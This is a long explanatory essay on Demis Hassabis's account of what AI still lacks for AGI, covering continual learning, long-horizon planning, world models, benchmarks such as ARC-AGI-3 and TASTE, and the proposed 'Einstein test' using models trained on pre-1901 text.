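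He studied the brain's solution for his doctorate. The hippocampus helps fit new knowledge into what a person already knows, partly by replaying important experiences during sleep. DeepMind borrowed the idea in 2013 for its Atari system, which trained repeatedly on stretches of its own earlier play. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AlphaZero, a later system that learned board games from scratch, was among the best work so far on continual learning. But he warned that games are much easier than "the messy real world", and that nobody had yet found a way for a large model to keep changing through use. (The phrase "goldfish brain", which heise online attributed to him, was Kantrowitz's.)

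Shenfeld, Damani, Hübotter and colleagues made some progress on forgetting in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), using a model as its own teacher. They gave one copy of the model a worked example of a task, had a second copy attempt the task without it, and trained the second to move its output towards what the first would have produced. This disturbed older abilities much less than ordinary training on the examples did, and a single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. But people still had to supply the examples and decide when to train, whereas Hassabis wants a system that learns what it needs from the job it is doing.

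The computer scientist Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (training by reward), is more ambitious. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They want a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning while using 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

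That confidence goes beyond the published evidence for the algorithm. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Lan and colleagues, 2024) tested continual backprop mainly on a different problem, in which a network that has trained on many tasks gradually loses the ability to learn new ones. The algorithm prevents this by regularly resetting a few of the network's least useful units. Continual learning requires a network to stay able to learn, but that ability doesn't guarantee that the network will remember what it learned before.

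### Why long tasks go wrong

Hassabis says current systems can plan over short periods but not over years. His example of a long plan is a student spending four years on a degree to have a better job in ten.

Much of the difficulty comes from errors compounding over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 37 percent (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per step, the chance rises to about 90 percent. A user asking single questions would hardly notice this improvement of less than one percentage point, but with it the agent usually completes the 100-step task instead of failing.

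The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. In practice, one early misunderstanding can make many later steps wrong. Fixing mistakes can also be as valuable as avoiding them on long tasks. An agent that found and fixed nine out of ten of its errors would do as well over 100 steps as one that made a tenth as many. This is why Gemini's chess is worrying, since the model identified its move as a blunder and played it anyway.

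Besides being reliable, an AI that makes long plans must predict what its actions will lead to, and Hassabis thinks this requires a world model.

### Planning in pictures

A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions. A robot with a good one could use its camera image to predict the results of several possible movements, then make the one that would bring it closest to its goal. It would repeat this with a new image after each movement. Hassabis described this to Kantrowitz as robots "being able to imagine many trajectories".

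On the day of the keynote, he told Albergotti that he could imagine AI "planning with visuals, not in text tokens but in visuals". He said people do this and thought AI would almost certainly need to as well. He didn't explain why, but text leaves out a lot. A sentence such as "the cup is behind the plate" doesn't give the cup's exact distance, angle or weight, all of which a robot arm needs.

His examples were Google products. The publication Every described the video model Gemini Omni as a world model that intuitively understands gravity, kinetic energy and fluid dynamics and will probably help train robots. Google Maps now uses Genie, DeepMind's generator of explorable scenes, to enhance Street View. Hassabis argues that a system that can generate 10 or 20 seconds of realistic video must have learned some "intuitive physics".

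It must have learned something about physics, but perhaps not enough for planning. Hassabis admitted to Kantrowitz that the videos only have to look right to the human eye and aren't completely accurate. A viewer won't notice if a drink gains a little volume as it's poured, but a robot doing the pouring might spill it. Small errors also build up over a long imagined sequence, just as they do over the steps of a long task.

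Waymo's simulations are a stronger example because the company has a practical use for them. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a simulator, based on Genie 3, that generates camera images and laser measurements of events its cars almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo can use it to prepare its driving software for such events, but what Hassabis means by planning is closer to a car imagining possible futures while it drives.

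A system may also be able to plan without generating pictures. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec, Scieur and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to predict a compact numerical summary of the next scene instead of every pixel. It planned simple control tasks up to 48 times faster than world models built on much larger pretrained systems, with competitive results. Yann LeCun, a co-author, has long argued that predicting every visual detail wastes effort on things that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves. The tasks were far simpler than driving, but the results suggest that AI may need world models, as Hassabis says, and that he may be wrong about the need for visuals.

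At Stanford, Hassabis said that the effectiveness of language models was "probably the only surprise" to him in 15 years of AI science. He hadn't expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. One of his explanations is that human testers, who live in the physical world, pass on a little of their understanding when they rate a model's answers as good or bad. If models can gain so much understanding indirectly, his confidence that AI will need to plan in visuals deserves some caution.

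### Asking the question

In the debate with Amodei, Hassabis called coming up with a question or theory "the highest level of scientific creativity" and said it is much harder than solving a problem someone else has posed. At Y Combinator, he used Go as an example. AlphaGo found a famous new move in its 2016 match, but he wants a system that could invent the game itself. He would describe only the qualities of the game, such as taking five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, and the system would have to produce one as good as Go.

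He also said in that interview that AI was "maybe" a couple of years from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and OpenAI's model solved one within five months. That result still falls short of his standard, because he considers it harder to write a new set of problems that top mathematicians would find worth a lifetime's work.

He was unusually tentative about the cause. He thought some form of reasoning by analogy might be missing, but also suggested that today's systems might already be able to invent something like Go "with a brilliant enough creative person" using them. The person would then supply part of the originality, so the system alone might not meet his definition of AGI.

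### Google DeepMind's ten abilities

Google DeepMind published a more systematic list in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides general intelligence into ten abilities, drawing on psychology and neuroscience:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting distraction
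- problem solving
- social cognition

The laboratory proposes to test AI systems on many tasks for each ability, using questions kept out of their training data. It would give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults and place each system within the range of human results. Each system would get a profile of its abilities instead of a single score, which suits jagged intelligence because an average could hide a complete failure at one ability.

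But the framework was a plan for measurement more than a set of finished tests. Good tests were scarcest, according to the framework, for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes for designing them. Several of the gaps Hassabis named fall into these categories. Continual learning is a form of learning, long-range planning is an executive function, and the "introspection" he found missing in Gemini's chess is metacognition. Google therefore had the weakest measurements for several of the abilities his forecast depends on.

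The framework also can't show whether a system meets his definition. Comparing a system with a broad sample of adults shows whether it matches ordinary people, but Hassabis wants the creativity of Einstein and Mozart, whom no ordinary sample would include. The framework's ten abilities also don't include understanding of the physical world, which he considers essential.

### How the list looked by December

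The biggest change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win, and a system scores well only if it does this about as efficiently as a person. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1 percent.

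Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. These scores are strong evidence that frontier models can now explore an unfamiliar situation, form a theory of how it works and act on it, at least in small artificial worlds.

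ARC-AGI-3 is much weaker evidence about continual learning. A model can win these games by keeping its discoveries in the context window, without changing its weights. The benchmark therefore measures how fast a system learns within a task, while Hassabis also wants the system to keep what it learned. The games also don't require plans that last for years.

Models did far worse on TASTE, which tests whether they can tell a good research idea from a poor one. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near 50 percent, the score expected from guessing, and Astra scored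 below that.

The test has only 92 pairs, so someone who guessed every answer would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, and the original 60 percent was barely distinguishable from luck. The newer models' lower scores don't establish that they had become worse, but nothing suggests they had improved. The gap between models and people is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of pairs. The proposals came from a single field, and even experts often disagreed, so TASTE is weak evidence about taste in physics or art.

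Within one month, the same model got a perfect score on one test of general ability and did no better than chance on another. Hassabis's complaint about jagged intelligence was still accurate at the end of 2026, but the kind of task on which models failed had changed. Judging ideas, where no computer can check the answer, was still a reliable example of failure, but working out the rules of an unfamiliar game no longer was.

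### Scale, better software or a new foundation?

Some people in the industry doubt that AGI needs any new breakthrough. In the debate with Hassabis, Amodei did not name anything that was missing. He pointed to the loop in which models help build their successors, and said he found it very hard to see how this could take longer than a few years. On this view, the gaps will shrink as models grow and as developers give them better harnesses.

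ARC-AGI-3 supports this view. Astra scored almost 30 percentage points higher on the adapted setup than on the standard one, so part of what looks like a missing ability may be a poor setup. Harnesses can also help with long tasks by storing notes, checking an agent's work and sending it back to fix mistakes. But a harness can only use judgments that some person, program or model can make. If the model can't tell a good research proposal from a bad one, asking it to check its own choice won't help much.

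LeCun and Sutton doubt that large language models are the right foundation. LeCun considers them a dead end, and Sutton says they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He reasons that the world is vastly more complicated than any system or simulation of it, so whatever a system learns in advance will be partly wrong and it has to keep correcting itself. If he is right, a model with fixed weights, however large, will always fall behind in a changing job.

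Hassabis is between these positions. He told Kantrowitz that large models would certainly be a "key component" of AGI, and that the only question was whether they would be the only one. The year's results make the dead-end view harder to defend, because a language model's score rose from almost nothing to very high on a test designed to resist memorised knowledge. Sutton's argument holds up better, since no frontier model has yet been shown to learn a job over months through changes to its own weights.

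The Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* questions what would justify confidence that researchers will solve every problem on his list within a few years, when they have worked on problems such as continual learning for decades. It suggests forecasting each missing ability separately instead of AGI as a whole.

Suppose, for illustration, that five abilities are missing and each has a 90 percent chance of arriving by a certain date. If they are independent, the chance of having all five by then is only 59 percent, and at 80 percent each it falls to 33 percent. Hassabis could answer that they aren't independent, because one good idea about memory and learning might lead to several at once. He could also point out that AI has recently solved other old problems much faster than most experts expected.

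Still, when AGI arrives depends on whichever missing ability takes longest to develop. When Hassabis shortened his forecast in October, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome. Continual learning and original judgment seem most likely to cause delay. The strongest reason to doubt the date he gave in October is that he has yet to point to a result showing that AI has either ability.

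## Would the Einstein test show that AGI had arrived?

Passing the Einstein test would be very strong evidence that a machine could do original science, but it wouldn't show that the machine had every other ability Hassabis requires of AGI. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained only on text from 1901 or earlier has very little training data by modern standards. Only small teams seem to have tried anything like the test so far, and their models have mostly failed.

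### Two dates and a board game

Hassabis has described the test with two different cutoffs. In February 2026, he proposed training a system only on knowledge up to 1911, then seeing whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, in The Asia Business Daily's English version of his remarks. The newspaper places the remarks at the New Delhi summit, but Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, traces them to a 17 February interview in Bangalore that was part of the same event.

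In May, on stage with Mike Allen of Axios, Hassabis moved the cutoff to 1901 and the target to the discoveries Einstein began publishing in 1905. His verdict hardly changed from February, when he said it was "clear today's systems couldn't do that". He told Allen that today's systems "clearly can't", though he saw no reason why future ones wouldn't.

The 1911 version gives the model much more of the answer. By then Einstein had published special relativity, argued that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, and calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight. A model trained up to 1911 would still have to find that gravity is the curvature of space and time, along with the equations that connect this curvature to matter.

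General relativity is easier to mark, though, because a grader could check two of its numbers. The finished theory predicts that starlight bends about twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911, and it accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century that Newton's theory couldn't explain.

The May version also has several possible targets. In 1905 Einstein explained why tiny particles jitter in a liquid, proposed that light comes in packets, set out special relativity and derived *E* = *mc*². A system that found all four would be far more impressive than one that found only the first.

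Hassabis has a companion test, in which a machine must invent a game as elegant as Go, not just play Go well. This test needs no historical data, and no one can leak the answer because it doesn't exist yet. But that also means there is no known answer to compare the machine's game with. Go has held people's interest for more than two thousand years, and a panel of judges couldn't quickly tell whether a new game would do the same.

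### What physicists knew in 1901

James Clerk Maxwell's equations, published in the 1860s, describe light as an electromagnetic wave with a fixed speed, *c*, of about 300,000 kilometres per second. Most physicists assumed that light travelled at this speed through the ether, an invisible substance thought to fill space. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how they split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them.

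If the apparatus moves through the ether at speed *v* and each arm has length *L*, light's round trip across the direction of motion should take (2*L*/*c*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The round trip along the direction of motion should take slightly longer, (2*L*/*c*)/(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so the times should differ by about five parts in a billion. Michelson and Morley's instrument was sensitive enough to detect this difference, but they did not find it.

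The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz still believed in the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel. If they shorten by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), the two times become equal, as the experiment found. During the 1890s he also worked out early versions of the Lorentz transformations, which convert positions and times measured by one observer into those of another moving past. They included a position-dependent "local time", which he treated as a mathematical aid. He published a more complete version in 1904, after the cutoff.

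A system trained up to 1901 could also have read Max Planck's law of 1900 for the light given off by hot objects. Planck derived it by supposing that energy is exchanged only in fixed amounts, *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the light's frequency and *h* is a constant. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes this as an assumption "with no place in classical mechanics". In 1905 Einstein proposed that light itself comes in packets of this energy. But the 1901 cutoff excludes some of his evidence. In 1902 Philipp Lenard reported that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal without giving each one more energy, which is hard to explain if light is only a wave.

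### The missing step

By 1901, then, physicists had much of the mathematics of special relativity but not its meaning. Einstein's theory starts from two postulates, which Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, sets out. The laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and so is the speed of light in a vacuum. From these Einstein derived the Lorentz transformations, including this one for time:

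*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Henri Poincaré, a French mathematician who came close to the theory, had called *t*′ "fictitious time", but Einstein took it to be "time plain and simple". At 60 percent of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a traveller's clock records eight years while clocks at home record ten. The *vx*/*c*² term means that two events in different places can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another. The theory does not require an ether.

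Lorentz could explain the experiments without taking this step. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, considers this kind of step the main obstacle for AI. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction draws conclusions from premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising.

Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Before Einstein, the only known conflict with Newton's theory of gravity was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. There was too little data for induction, and deduction couldn't supply its own premises. Zahavy grants that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, but calls such models "structurally incapable" of arriving at those assumptions themselves. He thinks they need world models that connect words to physical experience,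 because Einstein reasoned by imagining physical situations.

The history shows that the jump is hard, but it doesn't rule out a language model making it. Getting a model to produce unlikely hypotheses is easy. Recognising the good one among thousands of bad ones is much harder, though that ability might improve with training. Still, Zahavy's argument shows that the test should check for a new premise more than a long calculation.

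### What would a grader accept?

A year before Hassabis's remarks in India, *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposed a detailed protocol for a test of the same name, with special relativity as the example. A committee reviews the developers' training plan before revealing which discovery the system must reproduce. The developers then train the system on data from before that discovery and give it the questions that puzzled scientists at the time. A separate team answers its requests for experimental results if people of the period could have done the experiment. The system passes if its ideas are "formally equivalent" to the historical ones or go beyond them.

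Equivalent equations are not enough to show that a machine has rediscovered special relativity. Lorentz's theory, once he and Poincaré had completed it, used the same transformations and predicted the same results as Einstein's. A grader who checked only the equations might therefore pass a machine that had rediscovered Lorentz's theory, which still relied on the ether, instead of Einstein's.

A stricter grader could ask for three more things:

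- The answer applies the relativity postulate to all of physics, not only to electricity and light.
- It derives the transformations from the postulates, without assuming that matter shrinks as it moves through an ether.
- It treats the time on a moving clock as real time, and accepts that observers can disagree about which events are simultaneous.

Requiring *E* = *mc*² as well would be too strict. Einstein's first paper on relativity would have failed, because he published the equation in a separate paper a few months later.

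Checking predictions wouldn't be enough either. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan says, "We know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well," but testing whether it has understood is a different problem. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a *Nature* feature, describes an example from Mullainathan's research. He and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong.

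### Too little text, and some of it too new

Giving a current model a disguised version of the problem does not work as a substitute for building a historical model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment that shows why. The researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of competing explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The pairs came from three episodes in the history of science and two invented ones. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time when the names were left in, but only 48 percent when they were disguised, which is about what guessing would produce.

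Relativity was the exception. The model chose Einstein's interpretation over Lorentz's every time, whether or not the episode was disguised, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognizable even with the variables renamed. A current model's training data includes too much about relativity for a disguise to work, so a fair test has to start with a model trained from scratch on old text.

There isn't much old text to train on. Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a pre-1905 model on about 40 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion in 2024, roughly 375 times as many. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger collection of 260 billion tokens from before 1931, and they think it could grow to well over a trillion.

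Much of the text also contains errors because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30 percent as efficient as training on transcriptions by humans. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse for this purpose.

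Language is another difficulty. Planck published in German, and Lorentz mostly in Dutch, French and German, but the best-known historical models learned mainly from English. An English-only model has to rely on translations and summaries of the papers that Einstein could read in the original. Historical collections exist in other languages, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. But a fair test of the 1901 version would need a good collection of German physics.

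Keeping later knowledge out of the training data may be the hardest part. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or an old text may come with a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, yet the resulting model contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Hla's files have had a similar problem. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for one of the pre-1900 models, says that the standard version "includes some post-1900 data".

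A small leak could spoil the test. One misdated encyclopedia page on relativity might contain 500 tokens, or one part in 80 million of a 40-billion-token collection. A leak would cast doubt on a success much more than on a failure, because training on the answer makes the test easier.

### Hints and hindsight

Experimenters can also give the answer away in the question. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians to write the questions, and they don't want the system to know that an answer exists. Yet one challenge they suggest is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody in 1901 was trying to explain this as an established fact, so a system asked to do so would already have been told one of the strangest consequences of relativity.

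Modern knowledge can also enter through the training that teaches a model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge their historical model's answers. They admit that this inevitably pushes the historical model's behaviour towards the present, and an earlier version started to answer in the style of modern internet lists. Hla's page lists a final training stage called "discovery RL" (reinforcement learning). The rewards can steer a model towards relativity if they come from a person who knows the theory or a program that incorporates it.

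Hindsight can also help after the model has answered. If it produces 1,000 theories and a physicist finds one that looks like relativity, the physicist has done the hardest part, because nobody in 1901 knew which theory to look for. In a fair test, the system would have to choose its best answer before anyone marked it, and the testers would report how often repeated runs succeeded.

Even then, relativity would be only one case. Developers who knew relativity was the target could tune their methods to it, so Benrimoh and colleagues keep the target discovery secret until they have approved the training plan. They would consider one success remarkable and five or ten extraordinary.

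### What happened when people tried

Hla came closest to running Hassabis's test. According to 张, Hla trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. The prompts described phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. They also included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which led him towards general relativity.

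The model mostly failed. In its best answer, it suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is similar to Einstein's idea of packets. But it didn't develop the suggestion, and more often it imitated the language of old physics without following the reasoning. The lift was also a very large hint, which makes the failure on general relativity more significant.

Hla's other model, *GPT-1905*, fits the May version of the test better. According to its page, published under the username mhla, its training text covered Lorentz's theory of the electron and the first of Planck's work on energy, but nothing about relativity or photons. The page describes how Hla built the model and reports no attempt at discovery. The model's cutoff also allows text from 1902 to 1904, including Lorentz's more complete transformations, which would make its task easier than the one Hassabis set.

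Other teams have built historical models for different purposes. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) used a small one to imitate period prose, which it did better than a current model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduced TypewriterLM, and another group made the Ranke-4B family, which has several cutoff dates.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Text from before | Source |
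|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion | About 1914 | *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion | 1905 | mhla |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | *Wieszcz-XIX* |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | *Wieszcz-XIX* |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1931 | Levine and colleagues |

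All of these models are tiny. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as Hla's models have, and nobody would have expected GPT-3 to discover relativity.

Levine and colleagues' model, talkie, can't take either version of the test, because its training text covered both theories. But they ran a similar test of whether a model trained on nothing about digital computers could learn to program. They showed it some short Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, but only with single lines or small changes to the examples, such as turning a plus sign into a minus to reverse a cipher.

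Its results improved slowly as the researchers trained larger versions. They planned to build a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and thought they could eventually collect enough text to match the original ChatGPT. A model at that level would make the test more informative, but would still be far less capable than frontier models. The attempts so far only weakly support Hassabis's "clearly can't", because they show just that small models trained on poor transcriptions can't discover relativity, which few people doubted.

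### Is it a test of AGI or of superintelligence?

Elon Musk objected that Hassabis had described superintelligence rather than AGI, since almost no human could pass the test. Benrimoh and colleagues likewise presented their version as a test of whether a system has the potential for superintelligence, because a system that passed would match humanity's greatest intellectual achievements.

Hassabis's answer follows from his definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which Zaruko quotes him as calling "the only existence proof we have" of general intelligence. Einstein had a human brain, so by this definition AGI must be able to do what Einstein could do.

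This is consistent, but it combines the best abilities of different people into one standard. No one has been both Einstein and Mozart, so no individual human is generally intelligent by this standard. A machine that met the standard would be more capable than any person who has ever lived, so Musk has a good case about what the words ordinarily mean. If he is right, Hassabis's October forecast is also bolder than it sounds, because it implies that something many people would call superintelligence will arrive in 2028 or 2029.

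Passing the test also seems unnecessary for AGI as most people use the term. A machine that could learn any ordinary profession would transform the economy even if it never revised the laws of physics. Benrimoh and colleagues similarly accept that a system that failed their own test might still become superintelligent. They note that people were as intelligent as they are now for thousands of years before they had the data to make modern discoveries, and that AI depends on data even more than people do.

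Results from talkie support this. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. It did better than talkie on standard tests, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Old text makes a model weaker even at tasks that don't depend on modern knowledge. A laboratory's historical model could therefore fail the Einstein test while its ordinary model, built in the same way, was capable of new physics.

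Benrimoh and colleagues reply that nobody needs to read trillions of words to become a good physicist, so a system with the right design should manage with the text available in 1901. This is a fair argument about an ideal system. But if a laboratory built a system that needed far more text than a person does and still outperformed people at everything, it would be odd to deny that it was AGI because its design didn't work with less text.

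### Would one discovery be enough?

Hassabis said in February that a system passing the test "would be AGI", but his own definition of AGI is more demanding. He told the summit the same week that a true general intelligence "shouldn't be a jagged intelligence". A machine could discover relativity and still fail at easy questions, or forget everything it had learned when the conversation ended. DeepMind has already built a system that can do science worthy of a Nobel Prize but very little else.

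The best defence of the test is that discovering relativity takes many abilities at once. A system that had read everything published by 1901 would have to notice that the ether was a problem, doubt an assumption about time that very few people had questioned, and work out the consequences. A narrow program for finding equations couldn't do all of this. So a pass by a general-purpose model would be much better evidence of generality than a pass by a program built for physics. Abilities that the test doesn't cover would still need to be tested separately.

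In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, proposes a test based on ordinary work. The machine gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

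Ng's test avoids most of the difficulties with historical data. Judges can run it with the same model that customers use, repeat it with different jobs and compare the results with those of real people. They also keep the task secret, so developers can't prepare for it as they do for published benchmarks. The test covers some of the continual learning that Hassabis says is missing, because the machine has to learn a job from training and feedback.

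The weakness of Ng's test is the choice of jobs. Taking calls for a few days would fall far short of showing that an AI can do any intellectual task a human can, which is Ng's own definition of AGI. A convincing result would need many judges and dozens of very different occupations. Even then, a machine could pass in every one without having an original idea, since most jobs don't require new theories.

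The two tests complement each other because Ng's covers breadth and the Einstein test covers originality. Passing both would bring a machine much closer to Hassabis's definition than passing only one, though it might still lack the physical skill he mentioned in January. Ng thinks it would be useful if every system failed a first competition, because that would calm exaggerated expectations. His test is more practical for checking the October forecast, since someone could start running it now.

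### What the proofs of 2026 show

In May, the month of Hassabis's remark, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Much greater results followed, with the first AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also achieved with AI, in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

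On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, in the sense needed for calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it only continuously. The proof-checking language Lean confirmed the main result.

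These results show that AI can do more than repeat what it has read. They also make Zahavy's concession seem correct, because a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis should have no trouble deriving the Lorentz transformations from Einstein's two postulates, which takes a few pages of algebra.

But in each case people had already asked the question. Riemann's hypothesis was a precise statement, so everyone knew that an answer would be a proof or a disproof, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable form. Physicists in 1901 had no such statement. Many were asking why they couldn't detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and Lorentz gave a good answer. Einstein saw that the question itself rested on a mistake, because there was no need for an ether. A system trained to answer the questions people give it might have produced an answer as good as Lorentz's without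 seeing that mistake.

Hassabis draws the same distinction. He told Kantrowitz in an interview that no system could yet propose a conjecture or a new theory in physics, but added, "I think they're coming," according to The Singju Post's transcript.

Answering and framing overlap somewhat, however, because mathematicians often have to invent new concepts on the way to a difficult proof. According to 张, Mullainathan called even the Erdős result genuine conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of only searching through possibilities. He thought that the model, unlike Einstein, had still combined ideas already in the literature. That difference is less decisive than it sounds, since Einstein also had Maxwell, Lorentz and Poincaré to build on. AI can already supply some of the originality the test requires, at least when someone else has chosen the problem.

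Another difficulty with physics is that a theory can be logically consistent and still be false, whereas a mathematical proof is correct if it follows from the axioms. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objects to the common assumption that AI will solve physics next, after its successes in mathematics. The objection is a good reason to expect slower progress, because it may take years to test a new theory by experiment, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't propose the right theory in the meantime.

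Current models can answer many physics questions correctly. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports on a study in which physicists checked 250 answers that six widely used tests had marked wrong. Only 12 contained real physics errors. The rest were marked wrong because of problems such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers. After the researchers fixed the tests, scores that had been as low as 30 percent rose to as much as 94 percent. However, these tests used set questions, which can be answered correctly without proposing a theory.

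AI designed for physics may even be moving away from theories like Einstein's. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. Early programs extracted short equations from data, while newer neural networks often predict very accurately without an explicit equation. Relativity went the other way, from scattered results to two simple principles. An accurate network wouldn't pass the Einstein test, though it might be more useful to an engineer than a principle would be.

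### Using today's open questions instead

Benrimoh and colleagues suggest a second stage that avoids most of the difficulties with the historical test. Systems that had reproduced several old discoveries would receive all current knowledge and try to solve unsolved problems. Nobody could leak the answers, and the models would have modern data. In physics, the obvious candidate is reconciling general relativity with quantum theory, which physicists have failed to do for about a century.

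This would also suit Hassabis, who, according to Kanchwala, wants to use AGI on physics first. A confirmed new theory would convince many more people than a rediscovered old one, because no one could suspect that the machine had read it somewhere. The disadvantage is that confirmation can take years. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, but astronomers didn't measure the bending of starlight until the eclipse of 1919. If an AI proposed an equally important theory in 2029, physicists might still be testing it well after the dates in Hassabis's forecast had passed.

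## Are today's agents a practice run, and can AI improve itself yet?

How soon AI gains the abilities Hassabis says it lacks depends partly on how much AI can help build them. In May 2026 he thought coding agents were making engineers much more productive, but AI was not yet improving itself. People still directed the research at the leading laboratories in December, so he was still right to that extent. But by then Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on some kinds of task, probably mostly because of AI. That is a bigger effect than his phrase "soft self-improvement" suggests.

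He also thought that people could learn from today's agents how to live with much more powerful systems.

### Practising for AGI

An agent can change files, send messages or spend money before anyone checks its work. So companies and governments have to decide what agents may do, how to notice when one goes wrong, and who is responsible. They would face the same decisions with AGI, but mistakes would do more harm. This is what Hassabis meant when he told Axios that the coming year of agents was "a little bit like a practice run".

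The comparison to a practice run works if people can recover from the mistakes today's agents make, and if the lessons still apply to stronger systems. The first condition is fairly easy to meet because limited agents mostly do limited damage, but the second is more doubtful.

### The $917 operating system

Google's most striking evidence of autonomy at I/O was an operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, files and devices. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) describes how a team of agents in Antigravity 2.0 wrote one that could run a free version of the video game Doom. The project used 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to the Gemini 3.5 Flash model, and cost $916.92.

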